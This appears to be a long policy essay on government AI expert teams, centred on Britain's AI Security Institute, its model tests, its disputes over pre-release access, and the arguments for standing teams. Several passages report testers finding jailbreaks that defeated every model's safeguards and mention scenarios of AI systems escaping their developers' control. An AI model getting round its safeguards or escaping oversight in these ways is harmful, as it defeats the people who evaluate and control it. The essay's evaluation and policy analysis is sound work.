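When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, his department had about 1,500 civil servants and one researcher who worked on the most advanced AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD and had three years' experience. Eleven weeks later, the team had more than 50 years of combined experience. The figure had reached 150 years by the end of October, according to the summary of Hogarth (2023), in *Frontier AI Taskforce*, and 168 by January 2024. The unit had 23 technical researchers by that January and more than 30 by May.

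The advisers included Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for computing with Hinton; the head of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ; and Paul Christiano, whose definition of a slow takeoff Krakovna borrowed. One of the first partner organisations was ARC Evals, now called METR, which later investigated the Hugging Face attack.

A fast, well-connected outsider seems to have helped here, as in 2020, because good AI researchers and vaccine specialists are scarce and ordinary recruitment is slow. This part of the template therefore applies to AI too. The drawback is that a person who knows the industry usually owns part of it. Hogarth had to agree to sell holdings in companies that build foundation models.

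The choice of measure is less reassuring. In the third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) called the team's combined years of experience its "core KPI", or main performance indicator. Bingham's team could count doses, which are close to what the public wanted. Experience is an input, so a team could double it while learning nothing that made AI safer, and one veteran with 20 years' experience counts for as much as ten researchers with two years each. Good measures of evaluation work are hard to find, which is a sign of how far the new job had moved from the old one.

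### The institute and its changes of name

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration, and nine AI companies agreed to let governments test their next models before and after release. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, then made the taskforce a longer-term body called the AI Safety Institute. The Vaccine Taskforce was needed only until people had their vaccines, but an AI evaluator needs to keep working because companies keep releasing new models.

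The new institute tested whether models help people carry out cyber, chemical or biological attacks, how they affect individuals and society, what they can do when acting on their own, and how well their safeguards hold. It also ran the secretariat for an international scientific report on AI safety, chaired by Bengio. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) describes that report as inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The small organisation was therefore using two templates at once. The climate panel probably suited its task better, because the panel also assesses evidence and leaves decisions to governments.

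In February 2025 a Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), the technology secretary's letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, said the new name better matched a focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* collected objections from critics who thought the change narrowed the institute's purpose, since safety covers far more than security, including biased systems. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* pointed to the institute's new partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory and argued that using advanced AI in military and security work creates its own security risks, because the models are vulnerable to cyberattack.

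The intelligence links grew stronger that October, when GCHQ's former AI chief became interim director, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. Such links can help a testing team because judging a weapons risk requires some secret knowledge. But they make the team less suited to studying biased hiring software, so another body would have to do that.

### What the tests found

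The first published results, from April 2024, covered models that were already on sale. Testers found that some of the models could supply knowledge useful for harm as well as good, and that even basic "jailbreaks" (tricks for getting round a model's rules) defeated their safeguards. The institute also released Inspect, its software for running such tests, for anyone to use.

By December 2025 it had two years of results to compare. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* gives these figures:

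| What the institute measured | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on apprentice-level cyber tasks | Under 9% in 2023 | About 50% |
| Success on software tasks that take a person an hour | Under 5% two years before | Over 40% |
| Expert-level cyber task, needing up to ten years' experience | No model had completed one | One model did |
| Time to find a "universal jailbreak", one that works in general | Minutes | Several hours, in the next generation of models |

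The last row shows roughly a 40-fold improvement, but the testers still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tried. Barnett asks for this kind of evidence in place of analogies. It also fills a gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed in the public-health template, because a government can't monitor a danger unless someone on its staff knows how to measure it.

### Access that others could withdraw

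The institute needed AI models to test, as the vaccine team needed vaccines, but it could not place orders for them and generally could not demand them. In June 2023 the leading companies had promised "early or priority access". By May 2024 the institute had reported testing one advanced model before its release. That month the Commons science committee said it was concerned by suggestions that some developers had not let the institute test unreleased models, and it urged the next government to name any that refused. Access then improved, and in late 2024 the institute and its American counterpart tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

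MPs and peers asked whether the AI Security Institute should have legal powers. According to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a minister replied in July 2025 that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, and another gave much the same answer in October. That policy makes sense for a hospital's diagnostic software, but no hospital regulator tests general-purpose models before release.

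The weakness became serious in 2026. Coleman and Lawrence write that the institute was among the few organisations to receive Anthropic's Mythos model before release, and that President Trump's export controls on two later Anthropic models cut off its access in June. The controls restricted British access for three weeks. Mythos 5.1 was released on 1 September, and ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic did not submit the model to the institute, though it gave access to similar American organisations. It was the first Anthropic model the institute had missed in this way. Anthropic had not explained why, and British officials feared a wider protectionist turn among American companies.

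The government answered that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release only the week before. But on 25 September, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either company.

A legal right of access would have helped if the companies were merely reluctant. It would help much less if the US government forbade them to share a model, because a company facing conflicting demands will probably obey the government of the country where it keeps its staff and servers. Bingham's team faced export disputes too, but it had signed contracts and could spread its orders over several countries. Only a few companies, most of them American, build the most advanced models.

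### Did the findings change anything?

The institute's tests have changed safeguards. In September 2025 OpenAI said that British testers had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and that some had led to fixes. Anthropic said that it had restructured its defences because of one jailbreak the institute found. Both companies benefit from looking cooperative, but their accounts describe specific repairs.

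No company appears to have said that it delayed or cancelled a release because of the institute's findings, though one might have done so quietly. The institute can't require a company to do either, and its big report of December 2025 was not meant to recommend policy. The institute has to persuade others to act, unlike the vaccine team, whose decisions took effect once it signed a contract.

The clearest sign of the AI Security Institute's influence is in its own government. In late November 2026, its directors sent the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, a letter, published as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes their judgement that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much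 more capable systems. The directors also thought AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, though they were highly uncertain.

Burnham cited the letter to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair and promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. The institute will draft international standards for discussion. The Budget had added £500 million for testing AI, AI-powered cyber defence and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

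The letter wasn't the only cause. A cyberattack had forced Britain's work and pensions ministry to take services offline the week before, and Burnham said AI tools had assisted the attack. Even so, the technology department had one person who could have judged such a warning when Hogarth arrived in 2023, and by 2026 the prime minister had an organisation that could write one. The same statement offers companies the institute's help with independent evaluation, so the arrangement was still voluntary more than three years after the institute was founded.

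### Criticism and oversight

On 4 September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister to ask whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough and what reporting rules applied to such incidents (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She also objected to Anthropic hiring Matt Clifford for a global lobbying role while he remained chair of ARIA, a public research funder, which she called a clear conflict of interest. Clifford had advised ministers on setting up the 2023 taskforce and had been vice-chair of its advisory board.

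Her complaint was about ARIA, not the institute, but it shows a problem with outside leadership that would be easier to contain in a short vaccine campaign. A permanent evaluator keeps recruiting advisers and staff from the industry it tests, and some of them will return to it.

By October the political magazine *The House* had run a headline asking whether the institute was still fit for purpose. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credits it with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China, but says it is on a delicate path as calls for regulation grow. The institute depends on companies' goodwill, so it has a reason to avoid embarrassing them, but it would not be much of a check on them if it never did.

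The institute has not faced an inquiry like Hallett's, with powers to compel witnesses and compare its promises with its results. Most public information about its performance comes from the institute itself, ministers and the companies it tests. An auditor could ask how many models it received before release, how many days it had with each, which findings the developers acted on and what happened to the others. Publishing those figures every year would provide a measure of its work more like a count of vaccine doses than its staff's years of experience.

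### The second British taskforce

On 24 July 2026 Burnham's government announced another AI taskforce. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) again drew the vaccine comparison, saying that the Vaccine Taskforce had shown what "an empowered unit, with clear accountability to the Prime Minister" could do. This time the job was to transform public services, spread the use of AI and raise growth. The institute remained responsible for testing for danger and moved into the prime minister's office alongside the new unit.

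People have therefore used the comparison to support national capability in April 2023, risk evaluation a few months later, and faster adoption in 2026. It suits all three aims because it concerns how to run a unit, not what the unit should do, so it can appeal equally to a minister who thinks AI resembles a pandemic and one who thinks it resembles electricity.

Accountability was less clear than the announcement implied. Patrick Vallance chairs the taskforce and reports to the prime minister. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, leads the taskforce, which reports to him and to the head of the civil service. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported that Ilott, who had directed the 2023 taskforce, became the official in charge in August. Bingham ran the Vaccine Taskforce, although the announcement credited Vallance with leading it; he had pressed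 for it as the government's chief scientific adviser.

Tech.eu's *UK government AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance launches* (2026) noted that the government gave few details about the taskforce's remit. The announcement set no budget, deadline or numerical target. It placed the taskforce close to the prime minister, as the vaccine team had been, but left out most of what Coleman and Lawrence think made that team work.

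They want the rest copied too. Their taskforce would have its own budget, powers to direct departments that hold up AI projects, and the single aim of securing Britain's long-term access to advanced AI by the end of the parliament. It would publish a target for computing capacity within six months and offer American companies good terms for data centres in return for guaranteed access to their models. This would give the unit something to buy and trade, so it fits the vaccine template much better than evaluation did. But securing access is a different goal from safety, and a country that depends on data-centre deals for its access may be slower to criticise the companies that sign them.

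At least one appointment was meant to keep the two British bodies connected. In September, Jade Leung, the institute's former technology chief, became both its vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

### OpenAI's teams and the American committees

Other teams have had names that suggest emergency planning, but the reasons their founders gave were mostly about AI itself.

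| Team | Main reason given | Debt to an analogy | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Superalignment, 2023 | People may be unable to supervise systems much smarter than they are | None | Closed in May 2024 |
| OpenAI Preparedness, 2023 | Future models may bring catastrophic risks | Its name and some methods, such as triggers and drills | Its framework outlasted its first leader |
| OpenAI AGI Readiness | The company and the world need to be ready for AGI | Its name at most | Closed in October 2024 |
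| Pentagon AI futures steering committee, 2026 | The military needs to plan for advanced AI, including AGI | None in its legal mandate | Report due in 2027 |
| US Super Intelligence Force, 2026 | America must keep its lead and protect its citizens | A comparison of size only | Report due in early 2027 |

OpenAI launched the Superalignment team in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. It gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling superintelligence and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured so far. Nobody outside the company could enforce that promise, and Fortune later reported that the team never received its share. Both leaders left in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI moved the remaining members to other teams.

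The Preparedness team, which OpenAI announced in October 2023, borrowed more from emergency planning. Its framework called for safety drills and rated models' risks from low to critical in several areas, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, with each rating tied to rules on what the company could develop or deploy. The team's first head, Aleksander Madry, moved to other work in July 2024, but the company kept the framework and revised it in 2025. Written rules can remain in place when staff change, unlike a promise to two people, but the company can still change them.

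Miles Brundage led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which advised the company on whether it and the world were prepared for AGI. When he left in October 2024 and the team closed, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready. Like Exercise Cygnus, the team identified a shortfall, and OpenAI then had to decide whether to address it.

The defence budget law for 2026 required the Pentagon to set up its committee by April of that year. The committee must study where advanced AI is heading, what rivals are doing and how the military should adopt and control such systems, and report to Congress by the end of January 2027. Its members are senior officials with other jobs, so it has more authority than most expert teams, but its members have much less time for the work.

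President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton* traces the name to Trump's effort to rebrand AI as "super intelligence", though it sounds like the name of a response unit. Days earlier, he had ordered federal agencies to use the new term. His announcement said that many people consider the technology bigger than the Industrial Revolution and the internet, a comparison that conveys AI's importance but gives no guidance on how to design an office.

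Clayton is a lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* lists the other leaders as the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the federal personnel office and the Pentagon's technology chief. None of their biographies includes AI research. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, the force coordinates departments and has 120 days to report on risks, opportunities and the government's role. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due on about 1 February 2027. Clayton has already said that "the risk of not being first is high", so he is unlikely to recommend slowing down.

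One of its tasks does resemble emergency planning. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports that the force will review how the government learns of AI breaches and hacks and how it could respond better under existing law. The force will need technical help, and the United States has a separate centre that is the counterpart of Britain's institute. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that this centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the British institute's funding.

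## What are the arguments for and against a standing expert team?

Britain's institute found weaknesses that companies then fixed, but it couldn't make them hand over their models. The arguments another government has to weigh before setting up such a team apply to almost any version of it. Most of them don't depend on comparisons to pandemics or nuclear weapons, but people still use those comparisons to estimate how much good a team would do.

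### Hiring before the emergency

RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* says that AGI researchers at the research organisation keep finding that people must develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it arrives. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, apply the same reasoning to staff. They write that it takes years to recruit scarce specialists, arrange secure testing and design flexible legal powers, and that companies may pay ten or a hundred times a government salary. They want governments to employ more top specialists than today's rules require, so that some are available when needed.

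The Vaccine Taskforce fits this argument poorly, because Britain assembled it after the pandemic had begun. Ian Hogarth also hired a respectable AI team in only eleven weeks. A critic could conclude that money and a well-connected leader matter more than permanent staff.

Whether a government needs a standing team depends on how much time an emergency leaves. Kate Bingham's team had months before the first vaccine doses were due, and it could rely on an existing drug industry and regulator. For a research system that is slipping out of control, Wasil and colleagues want experts assembled within 48 hours. No government could find specialists, get them security clearance and teach them a company's systems in that time.

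Winter and Bullock also suggest a cheaper "reserve corps" of private-sector experts whom officials could call in. Its members would know the newest models from their jobs. But many would work for the company that had caused the emergency or for one of its competitors, so the government would still need a few people of its own who could judge the advice.

### Keeping options open

Hiring is one part of the strategy that Winter and Bullock, who both work at the Institute for Law & AI, call "radical optionality". Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now and build up their ability to regulate well later, if that proves necessary. The argument assumes four things: transformative AI could arrive within ten years; nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it; a technology with important military uses will eventually need some government oversight; and building the capacity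 for that oversight takes years. If all four are true, a government that waits until the danger is unmistakable will start too late, but it will probably get detailed rules wrong if it writes them now.

They give examples of rules that dated quickly. Personal computers made a 1992 American law on home taping mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it. A California bill vetoed in 2024 would have covered only AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. An expert agency could update such a threshold much faster than a legislature could.

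Most of the measures they recommend gather information, for example through company reports, whistleblower protections and government tests. They estimate that one reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. Taxpayers, not AI companies, would therefore bear the main cost of their strategy.

Libertarians object that a government given new powers will look for reasons to use them. Bullock (2026) concedes that he can't promise nobody will abuse the new authority. He replies that elected politicians should supervise the agencies, and that powers to hire experts and collect reports are hard to abuse. He does not recommend wider emergency powers, because a government could use them to punish its opponents. He gives the example of the US Department of War, which, in his view, appeared to misuse such powers against Anthropic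 after a contract dispute.

Wasil and colleagues, by contrast, want triggers that activate emergency powers. Without them, a team keeps fewer options open than the name "radical optionality" suggests. If the team discovered that a system was escaping its developer's control, someone would still need legal authority to stop the system. Winter and Bullock would leave new powers to the legislature, but they note that Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023.

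People who want strict rules immediately may see capacity-building as a way to postpone them. Winter and Bullock answer that such rules have no realistic chance of passing soon, so people who want them should support capacity-building in the meantime. In a shorter web version, they add the assumption that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks. A pessimist could reject that assumption and still want the team, because a warning is more useful to someone who expects trouble.

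One reader of Bullock's article liked that the strategy separates building a capacity from deciding when to use it, which officials failed to do with the swine flu vaccine in 1976. The reader thought that deciding when to use it would be harder, and the article offers less guidance on that decision.

### Tests by someone other than the maker

In other high-risk industries, the people who assess a risk are often separate from those who decide whether to accept it, so that commercial pressure can't easily override safety. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most AI providers had documented nothing equivalent. Only OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored above 25 per cent for having a board risk committee with explicit responsibility for AI safety. A government team could provide this separation.

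Private evaluators could also supply this expertise, perhaps faster. The policy writer Dean Ball argues that AI governance should depend on private mechanisms at least as much as on laws. Winter and Bullock agree that private bodies are useful, but reply that a public office must still license or supervise them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who co-wrote another plan for private regulators, accepts this, writing in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that private verifiers would still rely on "some basic pocket of technical competence within the government".

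Both kinds of evaluator need access to models, and the companies control that access. This creates a risk of capture, in which evaluators come to serve the interests of the companies they evaluate. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), outside evaluations typically happen when a company agrees to them or pays for them. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with "employee-like" privileges. Working inside a company lets evaluators see more, but it also gives them more to lose if they displease the company. By November, disputes over what evaluators could publish were already threatening their independence.

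The public at least pays the salaries at a government evaluator, but the evaluator's access to models can still depend on companies' goodwill. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) gives Britain's institute a fair mark for accountability because it publishes reports and its testing software. The paper also notes that when a company refuses to share an unreleased model, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public. The institute could publish a list of refusals, but it might hesitate for fear of causing more. A legal duty to publish the list would remove that dilemma.

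Recruitment creates another conflict of interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that individual auditors have no direct financial stake in the companies they assess, as American rules for financial auditors and European rules for aviation certification already require. The paper adds that many experts on the most advanced AI own shares in the companies that build it. A government can make recruits sell their shares, as Hogarth had to, but it can't easily stop them from hoping for a job at one of those companies later.

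### A danger between departments

A stolen AI model could concern the intelligence services, the police, the trade ministry and the health ministry, and each could reasonably expect another to take the lead. Wasil and colleagues therefore want the government to decide in advance who is responsible for what. The emergency unit they propose would forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate departments and alert national security advisers.

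However, a unit might be formally responsible for the problem while other departments kept the money, staff and legal powers it needed to act. The organisers of Exercise Cygnus and OpenAI's AGI Readiness team both found serious gaps but couldn't make anyone close them.

Advice can still have some force if someone has to answer it. A government could borrow from Hallett's deadlines and require a minister to publicly accept or reject each of an AI team's recommendations by a fixed date, so that the minister couldn't simply ignore them.

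A team might also make things worse by making others less careful. A hospital regulator may assume that the national institute has checked the model inside a diagnostic tool, while the institute assumes that the regulator will check the tool. A company may present the team's test as an approval, and a minister may answer a hard question about AI by mentioning the team. The evidence for this effect is indirect. Clarke's study of disaster plans suggests that official preparations can reassure people whether or not the preparations work.

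Defenders can reply that responsibility was no clearer before Britain had such a team. That seems right, but it doesn't make the effect harmless. As an inexpensive precaution, the team could publish a list of what it does not check, with the name of the body that should.

### One picture of the danger

In Wasil and colleagues' first scenario, some national security officials have heard of runaway AI research but treat it as a low priority, because they mostly worry about misuse and competition with China. A specialist team could correct this, but it could also replace one shared opinion with another. Groupthink had a part in Britain's pandemic planning, and researchers recruited for their concern about losing control of AI may pay too little attention to fraud or biased hiring software.

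Experts don't agree on what the main danger is. ITIF's *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) cites a 2020 survey that found it was no longer clear which AI risk scenarios experts considered most plausible. The statement also discusses a proposal by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman for an international panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but ITIF thinks the model has problems. If a small panel does agree, that may mainly reflect who chose its members.

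Governments can influence the answer in the same way. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* (2026), a member of Canada's AI strategy task force reports being one of only four people out of thirty who focused on safety, while the others were there to talk about growth. That may be a reasonable balance for a growth strategy, but such a group's silence about a danger shouldn't be taken as evidence that the danger is small.

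The usual remedy is to appoint people who disagree, but this can leave a team unable to give clear advice. A more practical version would have the team publish its disagreements along with its conclusions. Ministers would then know whether a recommendation depended on one view of the danger or made sense under several.

### Who should decide?

A team could be skilled, independent and varied and still have no right to decide for everyone else. SETI researchers face an extreme form of this problem. Their protocols require international consultations before anyone replies to an alien message but don't specify whom to consult or how. In 1977 a six-person committee chose the images and music that the Voyager probes carried. By 2008 about half a million users of the social network Bebo had taken part in choosing a message for a distant planet.

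Astrophysicist Peter Hatfield and legal scholar Leah Trueblood, both then at Oxford, surveyed the British public for *SETI and Democracy* (2020). The polling company Survation put their questions to 2,000 adults online between 2 and 5 September 2019 and weighted the answers by age, sex, region, income, education and past votes. Participants imagined that scientists had received an unambiguous message from aliens on a distant planet, and chose how humanity should decide on its response.

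| Who should determine the response | Share |
|---|---|
| A team of scientists | 39% |
| Elected representatives | 15% |
| A planet-wide referendum | 11% |
| A citizens' assembly of randomly selected adults | 11% |
| Don't know | 23% |

The second question was how people would vote in a worldwide referendum on replying. Of those surveyed, 56 per cent would vote to make contact, 13 per cent would vote against it, 10 per cent wouldn't vote and 21 per cent didn't know.

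Scientists were the most popular choice, but well short of a majority. Politicians, a referendum and a citizens' assembly together got 37 per cent, almost as much as the scientists. Trueblood told IFLScience it was "a bit surprising" that the option giving voters the most influence was among the least popular. Britain was in the middle of the Brexit dispute at the time, which may have put people off both referendums and politicians. The question also allowed only one answer, and when Hatfield and Trueblood asked people in person, most tried to suggest a mixture. They also asked visitors at a science festival and a stargazing event, pupils at two schools and Twitter users, and got fairly similar answers, though people who attend science festivals probably trust scientists more than most.

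Their paper mentions one real vote on creating an expert team. In 2010, 82 per cent of Denver's voters rejected a proposal for a seven-person city commission to investigate UFOs. They may have objected to the subject more than to the commission.

Hatfield and Trueblood agree with a view they attribute to Winston Churchill, that scientists should be "on tap, but not on top". Experts can work out what a signal is and how to communicate, but whether to reply and what to say also depend on values. They propose a team of scientists nominated by different jurisdictions, such as the global north and the global south, instead of by individual countries. The team would consult widely through polls and citizens' assemblies, ideally with a role for politicians who already specialise in science, such as the chairs of parliamentary science committees. They don't say who would choose the scientists for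 the global south, or what would happen if the team and an assembly disagreed.

They also treat COVID-19 as a rough rehearsal for first contact. Scientists who advised the British government suddenly faced as much scrutiny as leading politicians, other scientists set up rival sources of advice, and the public learned that experts disagree. Politicians still made the decisions about lockdowns. An AI team should therefore expect to be part of political arguments even if it only gives advice.

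The split between facts and judgements applies well to AI. Evaluators can report how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon, but officials whom voters can remove should decide whether to accept that risk for the sake of better medicines.

The survey's support for scientists is harder to apply to AI, because an AI expert may own shares in the company that wants to release the model, whereas an astronomer gains nothing from choosing one reply over another. The survey also didn't include the option of leaving the decision to a company, which is largely what already happens in AI, since firms choose what to build and usually when to release it. Even a team with a weak public mandate would have a better claim to share in those decisions than a firm with none. This strengthens the case for having a team, but doesn't show how much power it should have.

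Hasty decisions are a problem in both first contact and AI development. Hickman and Boatright think national leaders might answer an alien signal quickly for fear that a rival would answer first, and AI companies have the same reason to release models early. A citizens' assembly can't meet before every release, but it could discuss in advance what level of risk would justify a delay. NASA consulted citizens about a rare danger when planning its asteroid work. Issues in Science and Technology's *How Would You Defend the Planet From Asteroids?* reports that most of the six parts of the agency's request for ideas were technical, and that staff had to lobby for the one on public participation.

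Elected control can also conflict with independence. Another reader of Bullock's article pointed to a US Supreme Court decision of 29 June 2026, after which the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The reader doubted that an agency under such control could build the expert staff that radical optionality needs. If the president can fire the head of an evaluator over an unwelcome finding, the evaluator is more accountable to the president, but other people have less reason to believe its reports.

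### What would a team be worth?

The money may be spent on a danger that never arrives, as it was with swine flu in 1976. Whether a team is worth the money depends on how likely an emergency is, how much harm it would do and how much of that harm the team would prevent. The numbers in the following example are invented.

In a hypothetical case, a country spends £50 million a year on a team. Each year there is a 2 per cent chance of an AI emergency that would cost £100 billion without the team, and the team would prevent 5 per cent of that loss. The expected saving each year is 0.02 × £100 billion × 0.05 = £100 million, or twice the team's cost. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

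| Change to the example | Expected saving a year | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | £100 million | +£50 million |
| Cost doubles to £100 million | £100 million | £0 |
| Chance of an emergency is 0.5% | £25 million | −£25 million |
| Chance of an emergency is 5% | £250 million | +£200 million |
| Team prevents 25% of the loss | £500 million | +£450 million |
| Team prevents nothing | £0 | −£50 million |
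| Team makes the loss 1% worse | −£20 million | −£70 million |

The team breaks even if it prevents 2.5 per cent of the loss. For someone who thinks an AI emergency is almost impossible, no realistic team would be worth the money. For everyone else, the team's value depends mostly on the share of the loss it would prevent. The government can read the cost from a budget, and tests, incident records and forecasts provide some evidence about the chance of an emergency, though estimates vary widely. But no team has yet handled a major AI emergency, so nobody has observed the share of the loss a team prevents. It could be negative if the team leads others to take fewer precautions.

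People use analogies to fill this gap. If a minister calls the team a Vaccine Taskforce for AI, listeners will probably imagine that it would prevent much of the harm. Someone who remembers that Britain's pandemic boards stopped meeting will imagine that it would prevent almost none. Neither comparison measures what an AI team can do. People can also take their estimate of the chance of an emergency from an analogy without noticing. The invented 2 per cent is close to the yearly chance of another pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 in the modelling that Sharma and colleagues cite, but that modelling provides no evidence about AI.

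Winter and Bullock argue that even if there were a 95 per cent chance of wasting the money, the other 5 per cent would justify the cost "a thousand times over in expectation". If the team prevented a fifth of the loss in that 5 per cent of cases, it would prevent 1 per cent on average. The expected saving would be £20 million, which is less than the team in the example costs. For the expected saving to be a thousand times the cost, the loss would have to be £250 trillion, more than twice what the world economy produces in a year.

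Winter and Bullock do think the stakes are that large, since they expect a change at least as large as the industrial revolution. But with such stakes, even a tiny chance of helping would justify almost any measure, including two measures with opposite aims. Winter and Bullock accept that governments should avoid measures that do harm, so they still need evidence that a team would help. A team would also cost money and take good researchers away from other jobs.

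A team can also be useful in years without an emergency. In January 2026 two members of Congress met experts from RAND, the Carnegie Endowment and elsewhere to discuss "no-regrets" ways for the United States to prepare, according to FAS's *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026). In the example, if the team saved £30 million a year by testing the AI systems the government buys, it would break even by preventing only 1 per cent of the loss in an emergency.

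### Four designs

"Expert team" can mean several kinds of organisation, and an argument that supports one may count against another.

| Design | What it does | Main arguments for it | Main arguments against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory panel | Assesses and publishes evidence | Cheap, and many countries or groups can choose its members | No power, and the choice of members can decide its conclusions |
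| Evaluator | Tests models | Independent of their makers, and useful every week | Depends on companies for access and staff |
| Response unit | Coordinates departments and runs drills | Experts are ready, and someone owns the problem | Little to do in quiet years, and others may relax |
| Body with legal powers | Demands access and reports, and may halt a system | Companies can't ignore it | False alarms cost more, and a government may abuse the powers |

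Hatfield and Trueblood's proposal suits an advisory panel best, because a panel has time to consult and its influence depends on how many people accept its members. The proposal would be much too slow for a response unit, which also needs evaluators to tell it what the system in question can do. Britain began with an evaluator, which was probably the right order.

China has gone furthest towards giving officials legal powers. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), companies whose generative AI models could influence public opinion must register them and pass a security assessment before release. The paper treats these rules as a foundation for emergency preparedness. They give officials the access that Britain's institute has to ask for. But companies must also show that their models uphold "core socialist values", so the same power serves censorship,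 which gives real grounds for Winter and Bullock's worry about abuse.

A democracy could grant some of these powers without the others. It could give evaluators the right to test models before release and require companies to report incidents. Evaluators would then depend much less on companies' goodwill, and neither measure would let officials stop a product because they disliked it. The power to halt a system could belong to a minister, who would have to explain each use of that power to the legislature within days. The evaluators would give the warning, and voters would know whom to blame if the minister ignored it or acted on a false alarm.
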